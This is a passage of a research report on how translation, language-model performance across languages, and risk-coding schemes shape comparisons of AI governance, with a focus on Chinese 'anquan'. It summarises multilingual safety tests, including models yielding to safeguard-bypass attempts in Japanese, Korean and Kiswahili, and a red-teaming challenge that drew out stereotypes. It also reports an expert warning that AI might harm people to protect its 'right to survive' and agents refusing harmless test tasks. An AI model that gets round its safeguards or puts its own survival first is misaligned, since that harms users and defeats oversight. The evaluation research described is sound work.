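The word *anquan* is particularly hard to translate because Chinese engineers commonly use it for both "safety" and "security". *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, by Xingyu Zhao of Wuhan University, explains that engineers use "safety" for preventing a system from harming the world around it, and "security" for preventing outside threats from harming the system. A self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian has a safety problem, while one that a hacker can control has a security problem. Zhao proposes that Chinese engineers use *anbao* (安保) for security instead.

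Official Chinese usage can be broader still, covering more than either English word conveys. According to CSET's introduction to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, the draft standard on training data covers people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation, and the censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule.

*Anquan* appears twice in the title of the national standard on generative AI, 网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求. CSET translates the title as "Cybersecurity Technology – Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services", rendering the word first as "security" and then as "safety". The Chinese standard already had its own English title, which began "Basic security requirements". CSET explains in a note to its translation of the draft standard that either word is possible and that it chose "safety" in most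 cases.

Databases can then repeat these translation choices. AGORA holds the February 2024 version in CSET's translation, under the title *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Digital Policy Alert, another policy database, calls the 2025 standard *Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* and classifies it as cybersecurity regulation in one entry and copyright protection in another. Someone searching for Chinese rules on AI safety would find the 2024 version in AGORA but could easily miss its successor in Digital Policy Alert. Translation may not be the only reason for the cybersecurity classification, because the word "cybersecurity" in the standard's full title could also have led to it.

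When a count is small, the translation of one title can noticeably change it. Of the 40 Chinese titles in zh-ai-community's index, five contain *anquan*. Two of their English versions use "safety" and three use "security", including the title of the generative AI requirements. If the index used CSET's wording for that document, three titles would contain "safety" instead of two.

The choice matters even more in research on how governments present AI as a security issue. In the table of Chinese terms in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, *anquan* has 196 occurrences and the most connections with other terms, but the English column lists only "safety" as its translation. A reader who sees only that column could conclude that Chinese documents are mainly about preventing accidents.

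### One sentence, two translations

In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets national goals roughly every five years. Its resolution called on the government to 建立人工智能安全监管制度, which word for word means "establish artificial intelligence *anquan* supervision system". At least two English translations are defensible. The first column of the table gives the official one, then one that uses "security".

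| English version | Likely category | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" | Safety | China's leaders want to prevent AI from causing harm |
| "establishing a system for supervising AI security" | Security | China's leaders want to protect AI systems, or the state, from attack |

A study counting references to AI safety would find one for China in the first version and none in the second. Concordia AI notes that the official translations of some earlier documents used "security". A researcher comparing official English translations from several years might therefore conclude that China had become more interested in safety, when part of the change was in the translation.

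Ding solves this by writing "safety/security". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) does the same in places. The slash shows that the Chinese is ambiguous and lets readers decide which meaning applies. However, it slightly biases computer searches toward "safety", because "AI safety/security" contains the phrase "AI safety" but not "AI security".

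The Chinese term for artificial general intelligence is ambiguous in a similar way. Webster told Hendrix that it translates back into English as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Some people in China use it for a machine that could do almost anything, and others only for a language model that is useful for many tasks. Wasil and Durgin began their Chinese search with this term, so a match alone would not show that an official was worried about extremely powerful AI.

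### Official English versions

Official translations can differ from the Chinese on purpose. The name of China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Its official English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, which puts safety before development and calls the body an association instead of a research network. A literal translation would have worked in English, and Singer and colleagues report that Zeng Yi, one of the scientists involved in building the body, used one on a slide at the United Nations in September 2024, five months before the launch.

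Singer and colleagues describe the body's main function as representing China in international discussions, which may explain why its English name resembles those of foreign institutes. They also think Chinese leaders' immediate priority is economic growth through AI, which fits the word order of the Chinese name. But word order is weak evidence of what a government ranks highest, so neither name is a reliable guide to China's priorities.

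In *What is Lost in Translation?*, Mokry (2022) compared selected passages from 91 Chinese foreign policy speeches and documents from 2013 to 2019 with the government's own English versions. More than half of the documents contained differences, and almost half had at least one that changed the strength or substance of a statement. Every report to the Communist Party's congress differed from its translation, but most of the party leader's domestic speeches did not.

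In a summary of the research, Mokry reports that 91% of these differences in substance changed the intentions that China appeared to signal. In 70% of them, the Chinese version expressed more ambitions at odds with existing international rules. For example, the Chinese version of the 2017 congress report referred to accelerating the transformation of global governance, while the English version said only that China had encouraged its evolution. The Chinese versions also tended to describe threats in more detail, and the English version of Xi Jinping's 2016 speech to the G20 omitted a long passage on international problems.

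The documents Mokry studied are about foreign policy, and the most recent date from 2019, so these rates may not apply to AI policy. If AI documents follow the same pattern, comparisons that use official English translations will tend to understate the dangers that Chinese leaders describe at home. Checking takes fairly little work, since Mokry found that machine translations of the Chinese text revealed nearly all of the differences.

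The official English versions are still useful evidence for some purposes. Bell (2022), in *'Translators and traitors'*, notes that the foreign ministry's Chinese statements are aimed more at readers in China. The English versions are written with less concern for the government's image at home, so they may give a better idea of what diplomats actually told their foreign counterparts. Researchers could reasonably use them to study China's negotiating position, but should start with the Chinese when studying domestic priorities.

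Independent translators also make debatable choices, some of which make China sound more aggressive. *'Hawkish' interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*, a 2025 newspaper article that the site Pearls and Irritations republished, describes an example. A book by Rush Doshi, a former White House official, translated *xianshouqi*, a board game term, as "offensive moves". Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, objected to this and preferred "taking the initiative".

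CSIS's *Translation Matters* argues that one translation of a Chinese phrase critically affected the conclusions of a 2020 US State Department report about China. It recommends that experts routinely consult one another about how to translate key terms.

### How far context settles the meaning

Context often makes the meaning of *anquan* clear. Some compounds have standard translations, such as "cybersecurity" for 网络安全 and "functional safety" for 功能安全, which means protection against harm from malfunctioning equipment. Zhao accepts that context can be enough within a single established field. CSET also relied on context when it chose "safety" for the 2024 technical document on generative AI. Anyone who read the later draft standard in full would see that it was mainly about preventing models from producing forbidden content, whichever word was in the title.

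The Third Plenum resolution is harder to interpret. Its sentence about AI appears among public safety concerns such as pandemics, natural disasters and cybersecurity, a list that mixes accidents with deliberate attacks. Singer and colleagues note that the resolution does not specify which AI risks it covers. An official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, while a later newspaper article by a senior official in Jiangsu province called for research on "frontier safety technology".

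"Safety" is probably the better translation here, since the government chose it and the list covers far more than attacks. "Security" could also hide a Chinese concern about AI accidents. But many English-speaking specialists associate "AI safety" with loss of control, which the sentence does not mention, so "safety" could make Chinese leaders seem more worried about frontier risk than the resolution alone shows.

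Context helps only if the person coding the document can see it. AGORA warns that its copies of CSET translations may leave out the translators' notes, so an annotator may never see CSET's explanation of *anquan*. AGORA's annotators read each document in full, which should allow them to correct for a misleading title. Researchers who count keywords, search titles or code short extracts have much less context.

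### Translation from English into Chinese

The same problem arises when English is translated into Chinese. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to emphasise crime and national security. Zhao mentions the change, which a Chinese reader could miss unless the translator added an explanation. Zhao also discusses "security-informed safety", the idea that engineers should consider attacks when they judge whether a system is safe. If "security" and "safety" are both translated as *anquan*, the phrase becomes roughly "safety-informed safety".

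The title of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is ambiguous in Chinese for the same reason. Chinese experts influenced the report directly, without relying on translation. Singer and colleagues report that, for the 2025 edition, Zeng Yi served on the expert panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write the text.

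Officials and engineers who do not read English depend on translations and the Chinese press. An English-language article about the 2026 edition in the state-run *China Daily* said that China produced 24.2% of notable AI models in 2024 and that the report highlighted China's own safety framework. Because the article was in English, it does not show what reached Chinese-language readers.

Translating a term into Chinese and back into English can make authors who agree appear to disagree. A Chinese author might adopt an idea from an English paper on AI safety and call it *anquan*. If a translator then turned *anquan* into "security", a comparison could wrongly show the two authors as having different priorities. Agreed vocabulary would reduce this risk. According to Concordia AI, experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have developed parallel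 glossaries of AI terms to try to standardise their meaning.

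## How language models perform outside English

A language model can translate a policy document in minutes, while CSET took a median of about eleven months to publish translations of recent Chinese AI standards. Researchers who cannot read Chinese or Arabic therefore depend less on what someone else has chosen to translate. But models handle some languages much better than others, and readers cannot tell from a fluent English summary whether it misrepresents the original.

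Models' safeguards also vary by language. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language. A comparison based only on English safety tests can miss this danger to people who use the model in that language.

### Where errors enter

Comparisons now use models for up to four tasks: translating documents, finding relevant passages, summarising them and sorting them into categories. A translation can give an ambiguous term the wrong meaning, and a search can miss a relevant passage. A summary can turn a tentative sentence into a firm one. Sorting can put a warning about loss of control under ordinary product safety.

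Small error rates compound over several steps. Suppose a model handles a passage correctly 95% of the time at each of the four steps, and errors at different steps are independent. The model then handles the passage correctly at all four steps about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). If it is right only 85% of the time at each step in another language, that falls to about 52% (0.85⁴), so a ten-point difference at each step becomes a 29-point difference in the result.

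Models usually do worst in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. A model trained on few Telugu laws, for example, has had little chance to learn Telugu legal terms. Even a language with many speakers can have little text. Cantonese has over 85 million native speakers, but it is mainly spoken and has no standard written form, as Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

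The way models split text into pieces, called tokens, adds to the problem. Developers usually choose these pieces by how often they occur in a large sample of text, much of it English. A common English word is often a single token, while a word with the same meaning in Telugu or Swahili may take several. The model then has to infer the word's meaning from fragments. A document in such a language also uses up more of the limited number of tokens the model can process at once. If a language needs three times as many tokens as English, a model that can process 90 pages of English at once can process only about 30 pages of the same material in that language.

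### Translating specialised terms

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so a fluent English translation can still mislead. *How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?* (2025) tested how often the expected English word or phrase appeared when models translated a sentence. From Chinese into English, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, produced the expected term only 53.2% of the time.

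The terms came from several specialised fields, and policy was not the main one. The test also counted reasonable synonyms as failures, such as "security" where the reference translation said "safety", so the result overstates how often the translations were bad. Researchers who search machine translations for a fixed English phrase have more reason to worry, because they could miss many relevant passages that a model translated acceptably in other words.

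Results from a more recent model look better, though the task was easier. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to translate short English phrases into 15 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Thai and Swahili. A different model checked all 1,770 translations and gave 88.9% of them its top score for equivalence. The riskiest to translate were single words that express a point of view, such as "questioning" or "defending". Such words also matter in policy documents, where the choice between "noting" a danger and "warning" of it may show how seriously a government takes it.

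Translation software can also confuse closely related languages. Canada's AI safety institute used Microsoft's Bing Translator to translate test questions into Cantonese. According to Vij and colleagues, the software often confused Cantonese with Mandarin and inserted simplified Chinese characters, so a native speaker had to correct the text heavily. A current language model might do better, but a researcher who reads neither language would find such mistakes hard to notice.

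### Finding the right passage

The system that Ford and colleagues built to answer questions about AI rules shows how a search can fail even when the right document is in the collection. The system divides its documents into 38,750 passages and converts each one into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. It converts the user's question the same way, then sends the five passages whose numbers are closest to a language model, GPT-4o, which writes the answer.

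Ford and colleagues tested the system with 50 questions, half about a single jurisdiction and half comparing several. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on two measures. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. Relevancy measures how fully the answer addresses the question.

| Type of question | Questions scored | Faithfulness | Relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|
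| One jurisdiction | 25 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Comparison | 24 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| All | 49 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The comparisons were slightly more faithful but clearly less relevant. The failed comparison of Egypt and India scored 0.86 for faithfulness and 0 for relevancy, because the answer was accurate but contained little about India. The search did not retrieve enough from the collection's two Indian documents. A question comparing the African Union with Asia failed at an earlier stage and received no score, because the system could not identify the jurisdictions involved.

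The question about Egypt and India was one of five that scored 0 for relevancy. If all five were comparisons, the remaining 19 averaged about 0.95, which would mean comparisons usually worked well but sometimes failed completely. Ford and colleagues link the failures to regions with few documents, including Africa and South America. They also blame the search method, which tends to return several similar passages from one country instead of some from each. They suggest searching for each country separately and combining the results.

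For questions about one jurisdiction, the system also favours enacted laws over strategies. It measures the distance between the question and each passage, where a smaller distance means a closer match, and multiplies it by 0.6 if the passage comes from a law in force. A strategy passage at a distance of 0.50 would rank below a less relevant legal passage at 0.70, because 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.42. This helps a lawyer looking for binding rules, but it can hide a priority from a researcher, because governments often explain their fears in strategies.

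All 50 questions were in English, and the published scores do not separate the 47 documents in their original language from the rest. The scores show that the system can answer English questions from a mostly English collection, but not how well it matches an English question to a relevant passage in a language such as Portuguese. If such passages match less closely because of their language, they could drop out of the results as the Indian ones did.

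### Reading and summarising policy

Models can also read a document without translating it first. *POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with recent government policy texts, 500 in Chinese and 500 in English. The models had to find and interpret clauses, propose solutions to practical problems, and judge whether an action complied with the policy. Most did better in English. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, scored 0.69 on the English texts and 0.58 on the Chinese ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had the best score on the Chinese texts, at 0.79.

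The documents may explain part of the gap, if the Chinese policies were longer or harder than the English ones. Even so, DeepSeek-R1's score suggests that Chinese policy text is not especially hard for a model with enough training in Chinese. None of these studies includes a similar test of policy documents in Swahili, Telugu or Farsi.

The language of a researcher's instructions can also affect the result. Amayuelas and colleagues tested this with 11 models from five countries, including the Chinese models Kimi-K2 and Qwen-Plus, in 16 languages and on 14 topics, one of which was AI regulation. For each model, language and topic, they requested ten passages in favour of a policy, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They then measured where the neutral passages fell between those for and against. They did not have to decide what a neutral text should contain, because they compared each model's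 neutral passages only with its own other passages in the same language.

On AI regulation, the neutral position varied about three times as much between languages as between models. Across all topics, language explained 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model 12%. Switching models would not remove the pattern, which was similar in all 11. No language leaned consistently to one side across topics, so researchers cannot correct the results by applying one fixed adjustment per language.

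Amayuelas and colleagues found that 88% of all the variation between individual passages came from differences between the ten prompts used for each combination, mainly in their wording. Only the remaining 12% was systematic. Language accounted for 62% of that 12%, or about 7% of the total, and the choice of model accounted for little more than 1% of the total. They translated the prompts only once, so they could not fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of their translations. Replacing one word in a prompt with a near-synonym moved the neutral position more than half as far as changing the language did.

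This experiment is only partly relevant to governance comparisons. The models wrote from what they had learned in training, while a comparison normally gives the model a document to summarise, which leaves it less room to add a slant. The findings apply most directly to researchers who ask a model what a country thinks about AI without giving it a document. They also give other researchers a good reason to write all their instructions in one language and repeat each request in several wordings.

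### Chinese models on Chinese politics

A team studying China could reasonably choose a Chinese model because it reads Chinese well, but its answers on political subjects may reflect the Chinese government's position.

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues. DeepSeek's answers supported the Chinese government on all five questions about China, including its treatment of minorities and its claims in the South China Sea. The other eight models' answers mostly took the opposite side. In disputes between countries with different languages, such as Greece and Turkey, the models' answers tended to support the country whose language the researchers used, and the position reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases.

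Two other studies suggest that the political effect is real but narrow. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) asked DeepSeek and four Western models to rate how acceptable people's conduct was in moral dilemmas. DeepSeek's ratings differed most from the others when the question was in Mandarin and concerned institutions, such as in cases of corruption. The paper attributes this to content moderation, though the difference was modest, at 0.158 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap between the two sets of ratings).

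*Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) examined how models describe ethnic communities that live on both sides of a border. One kind of distortion, which the paper calls "political substitution", appeared only in Chinese models. In a test of newer models, it occurred nine times in Qwen3.6-Max and never in Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6. But all three models, including the two Western ones, described these communities' identities more rigidly in Chinese than in English.

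None of these studies tested models on AI safety, which is a much less sensitive subject in China than Tibet or corruption. A Chinese model might summarise a technical standard on AI well. The risk is greater for documents that combine AI safety with political control, as China's rules on generative AI do. A team could give the same Chinese passages to one Chinese and one Western model, and ask someone who reads Chinese to check the passages where the outputs differ.

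### Sorting by model

The closest evidence on how well models sort text in different languages comes from safety testing. Researchers often use one model to label another's answers as acceptable or unacceptable, then compare those labels with human ones. The labeling task resembles sorting policy passages into categories because both require a model to apply written definitions to a short text.

Vij and colleagues report a study in which government institutes from eight countries and the European Union compared a model's judgments of answers with those of human annotators. The model and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi and 8.3% in French. Japanese and French have plenty of training text, so a lack of data cannot be the only cause. In the most common type of disagreement, the model approved an answer that began with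 a warning but then gave harmful information.

A similar mistake could distort a governance comparison. If a policy document opens with general support for innovation and then describes a serious danger, a model might classify it by its opening alone. The MIT team tested its models against human reviewers before mapping AGORA's documents, but those documents are mostly in English. Researchers who work in several languages would have to repeat the test in each one, because good results in French would not guarantee good results in Telugu.

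### Safety tests by national institutes

Vij and colleagues describe an exercise intended mainly to improve methods for testing safeguards in different languages. Singapore's AI safety institute led it, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Participants tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 test questions on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards.

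Averaged across languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results were usually slightly worse in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. The models were weakest against attempts to bypass their safeguards, where at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 percentage points below the best other language for one model and about 14 below for the other.

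In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 points. A government that tested only the better model could conclude that Kiswahili speakers were well protected, even if many of them used the other one.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the network's next exercise in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. They tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. In nine languages, the agents faced situations that involved fraud or a risk of leaking private information. An agent passed if it handled the task safely.

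| | Vij and colleagues | Seah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the models did | Answered questions | Carried out tasks with tools |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Average safe results, by model | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| English compared with other languages | Usually slightly better | Better for one model only |
| Disagreement between AI and human judges | Up to 18.9% | 15% to 41% |

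The second exercise found much lower scores but no consistent pattern by language. The overall score was slightly higher in English than in the other languages, at about 40%, but only because one of the two models did better in it. The agents also failed for reasons unrelated to safety, so the low scores are weaker evidence of unsafe behaviour than they first appear. In English, the agents could not complete about 30% of the harmless tasks, and an agent that refused a harmless request or could not use its tools usually counted as having failed. Errors in translating the tools' code caused further failures.

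Both exercises used a single set of results for each language and few human annotators, so small differences between languages may be due to chance. Seah and colleagues report that the AI judges disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on AI judges would therefore get its least reliable results in some of the languages where it most needs good ones.

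The tests also reflect someone's view of which harms matter. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that in the first of these two exercises, Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures, and the records don't show that it had the right to repeat the test, though the institutes discussed the categories of harm together. Kenya also wrote ten fraud tasks for the later exercise. But a good score in Kiswahili shows only that a model avoided the harms tested, which may not include the ones that worry Kenyans most.

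### Harms that translated tests miss

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has also tried to find harms that do not appear in English tests. It organised a red-teaming challenge, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that more than 350 people in nine Asian countries took part and drew out over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages, including geographic, ethnic and gender biases. Because that total depends partly on how many people tried and for how long, the challenge was more useful for discovering which stereotypes to test for than for measuring how often models fail.

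Testing for bias has to be done locally. Liu, Bono and Pierri (2024), in *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies*, tested Baidu's search engine and the models Ernie and Qwen on 240 social groups in China, including people from the north-east and graduates of part-time degree courses. A test translated from American English would probably not mention either group, however good the translation.

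Researchers have studied AI safety much less in other languages than in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers and found about ten times as many studies of English as of Chinese. About half of the English-only papers never named the language, so readers could easily assume the results hold for models in general. Developers reported multilingual safety work for only five of 24 leading models.

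*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) criticises earlier reviews for including African languages in a broad "low-resource" category. Swahili and Telugu may both belong in that category, but a model can be safe in one and unsafe in the other.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, reports that public tests of whether models can help with advanced cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English. It also says that developers rarely do safety training in other languages, and then only in a few widely used ones. The national institutes found fairly small gaps between languages, but their tests covered crime, fraud and privacy, so the findings may not apply to the more serious dangers of advanced cyberattacks and these weapons.

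### What an English-only score hides

The invented scores below show how a single number can mislead. Each is the percentage of dangerous requests that a model handles safely.

| | English | French | Mandarin | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 98 | 96 | 94 | 60 | 87 |
| Model Y | 88 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 87 |

In Swahili, Model X mishandles 40 of every 100 dangerous requests and Model Y mishandles 14. An English-only test makes Model X look much safer than Model Y, and an average across languages makes them look equal. Yong and colleagues also show how an average can hide how poorly a model performs in its worst language. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to report results separately for each language and type of harm.

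Some language models are less safe in English than in other languages, so researchers cannot correct an English safety score by assuming that every other language is worse. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from five families of models. They tested 61 configurations, each a model with a particular randomness setting, and 22 of them failed more often in English than in any other language tested. xAI's Grok models gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as most earlier research would have predicted.

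The 22 cases are not fully independent, because 16 of them are Grok models and the researchers counted the same model again at each setting. Still, the Grok models' better results in other languages seem to be real. The researchers found that failure to understand a request, which can make a model appear safe, explained only 2.2% of the Grok responses they checked.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate the possible causes of a failure. They estimated the probability of a safe response as:

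P(safe) = σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

Here *θ* is the model's general ability to respond safely, and *δ* adjusts it for the language. *β* is the request's difficulty in English, *γ* is the difficulty the language adds in general, and *τ* is any extra difficulty specific to this request in this language. *α* measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones, and the function σ turns the result into a probability. In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero.

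Suppose that *α* = 1, *θ* = 2 and *β* = 0. In English, the probability of a safe response is then σ(2), or about 88%. If *δ* = −0.5, *γ* = 0.3 and *τ* = 0.7 in Swahili, the probability falls to σ(0.5), or about 62%. An ordinary safety score would show only this 26-point fall. The formula also shows that nearly half of the change inside the brackets (0.7 out of 1.5) comes from this one request, so the developer should look at what is unusual about the request in Swahili before retraining the model on the whole language.

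Poor translation of the test questions usually did not explain such cases. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, although serious mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. Native speakers also found other requests that were well translated but had a different cultural meaning.

### Models of 2026

Newer models are better at working with languages. *The IOL-AI Challenge*, by Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, reports that one leading model reached gold-medal standard on new problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, where contestants work out the rules of unfamiliar languages from a few examples. The result is impressive for languages with little training text. However, an olympiad problem contains all the information needed to solve it, while a Swahili policy document may depend on legal terms and local institutions it does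 not explain.

Scores for everyday work are harder to interpret. In *Multilingual Evaluation Surface*, a benchmark from the translation company LILT, Claude Opus 5 completed 73.7% of programming tasks set in ten languages, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash (67.3%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (64.5%). These averages could hide a poor score in one language. LILT (2026) also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 83 tasks in 31 languages, and its pass rate was lowest in Chinese, at 22%. But the task writers were trying to make the model fail, so the result is weak evidence of how well it reads Chinese in general.

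Zhang and colleagues found that the safety gap between English and other languages has closed or even reversed for Grok and DeepSeek models, while most of the GPT and Claude models they tested were still safest in English. They mainly tested smaller and cheaper models, some of them well over a year old. The two models in the first institute exercise date from 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer and may be safer in every language, but each language would need to be tested separately to confirm this.

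Cheap machine translation has now removed much of the original difficulty of reading Chinese policy in English. A researcher can get a usable English version of a new standard on the day it appears, and Mokry's work on official translations suggests that even machine translations from several years ago were good enough to reveal most substantive changes. The same is probably true of French, German, Spanish and other languages with plenty of text. A model still cannot translate a standard that the Chinese government has not released, or determine what *anquan* means in a sentence that is ambiguous in the original.

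The case is much weaker for languages such as Kiswahili and Telugu. In the institutes' tests, models produced more meaningless text in both than in widely used languages, and one agent tested by Seah and colleagues answered Telugu tasks in Telugu only about half the time. Those models were not the best available, so current ones may do considerably better. Until someone tests them on policy documents, a researcher who uses machine translation for these languages should have a fluent reader check a sample of passages, including some that the model judged irrelevant.

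## The risk categories used to sort documents

After reading a Chinese or Portuguese document, a researcher has to assign each passage to a risk category. If the coding scheme has no category for a concern, that concern drops out of the results, even when the document is in the corpus and the translation is accurate.

### How categories turn text into findings

A coder reads a passage, compares it with the written definition of each category, and records every category that fits. Researchers then count the records for each country and compare the totals, which leave out anything that fits no category.

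AGORA's codes fall into five groups: risks, possible harms, strategies for governing AI, incentives to comply, and fields of application such as medicine or finance. Annotators attach the codes to whole documents, so a law with forty paragraphs on discrimination and one sentence on cybersecurity can get one code for each, with no sign of which mattered more to its drafters.

A missing category also inflates the shares of the categories that remain. Suppose a Chinese standard contains 100 passages about risk: 60 on banned content, 30 on discrimination and 10 on loss of control. A researcher whose scheme has no category for banned content misses the main priority and counts only the other 40 passages. Discrimination's share rises from 30% to 75%, and loss of control's from 10% to 25%. In general, if a share *m* of the passages has no category, every other category's share grows by a factor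 of 1/(1 − *m*), which is 2.5 here.

### Selecting only statements about extreme risk

Wasil and Durgin avoided the language problem by searching in Chinese, but they selected statements that acknowledged extreme risks from AI or threats to safety and security. They favoured statements by officials, senior professors and experts at leading companies, and did not try to describe the debate about how likely these dangers are.

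A sample like this can disprove a sweeping claim, such as the claim that Chinese experts ignore loss of control, because one counterexample is enough. Wasil and Durgin found several. For example, in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Bingxing Fang of Guangzhou University warned that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive".

The sample cannot show how common the concern is. If 20% of experts in one country and 2% in another have warned of extreme risk, a researcher who quotes ten worried experts from each will still end up with two equally alarming lists. Wasil and Durgin describe the Chinese scholars who fear an existential catastrophe as an influential minority. They may well be right, but their method cannot show whether these scholars are a minority.

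The paper did not apply its filter strictly, which turned out to be useful. It also quotes Chinese rules on "illegal, unhealthy information", which have little to do with extreme risk, and names the control of political content as a difference between the two countries. It reports that China is very concerned about equal access to AI, but the passages it quotes on access all come from one document, China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. It discusses them under international cooperation, so someone who read only its findings on safety would miss them.

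### Sorting American and Chinese documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al.) draws on 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, which researchers fluent in Chinese and English read in the original. The team adapted AGORA's scheme to code individual passages, extracted 430 of them, and then graded how far the two countries agreed on eight risks.

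| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Lack of privacy |

The researchers concluded that the countries had at least moderate overlap on every major risk in the study except privacy. But the list of risks has no category for political content, social stability or equal access to AI, even though the researchers remark in their recommendations that Chinese tests of AI models concentrate more on politically sensitive content. They worked from the Chinese originals, so better translation would not have fixed these omissions.

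A category can also be too broad. "Dangerous capabilities" covers weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy and self-replication, but gets a single grade of moderate. Siddiqui and colleagues found quite strong overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and little recognition in China of persuasion as a danger. They found some Chinese concern about self-replication and evasion of human control, but much more discussion of both in the United States. The single grade does not show how the countries differ on loss of control.

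The choice of documents also affected the results. Siddiqui and colleagues left out state and provincial policies, international declarations, think-tank reports and court decisions. They wanted to study what each government tells its own public, which is sensible because official Chinese translations can differ a lot from the originals. But these exclusions would probably rule out the Global AI Governance Initiative, including the statements on equal access that Wasil and Durgin quoted.

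The weak result on privacy may have a similar cause. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that by focusing on AI policy they may have missed agreement in related areas of law, and give China's Personal Information Protection Law as an example. The Chinese and American documents also differ in type. Companies issued 13 of the 30 Chinese documents but only three of the 14 American ones, and much of the American material comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded. Some apparent differences between the countries may therefore be differences between company white papers and a presidential order.

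Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate a formal score for agreement between coders. An editor checked samples of the coding, and two authors graded each overlap independently, then discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus. A common formal score is Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of passages on which two coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder marks 10% of passages as "dangerous capabilities" and they agree on 91% of all passages. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so *κ* = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Most of the 91% agreement comes from passages that neither coder marked. Of the passages each coder marked, the other marked only 55%.

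Without a score for agreement between coders, readers cannot tell how much the results depend on who did the coding. Even with a high score, a category could still be missing, because two coders using the same incomplete list can agree perfectly.

### The same passages under two schemes

China's 2025 national standard on generative AI has 31 risk categories. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, these cover content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. The table lists a few passages with their category in the adapted AGORA scheme and the Chinese category that fits best, to show how the choice of scheme affects their classification.

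| Passage or topic | Adapted AGORA scheme | Chinese category |
|---|---|---|
| Content that damages social stability | None, or "dangerous capabilities" | Content safety |
| Equal access to AI for all countries | None | Societal risk, or inclusiveness |
| Help with hazardous chemicals | Dangerous capabilities | Content security |

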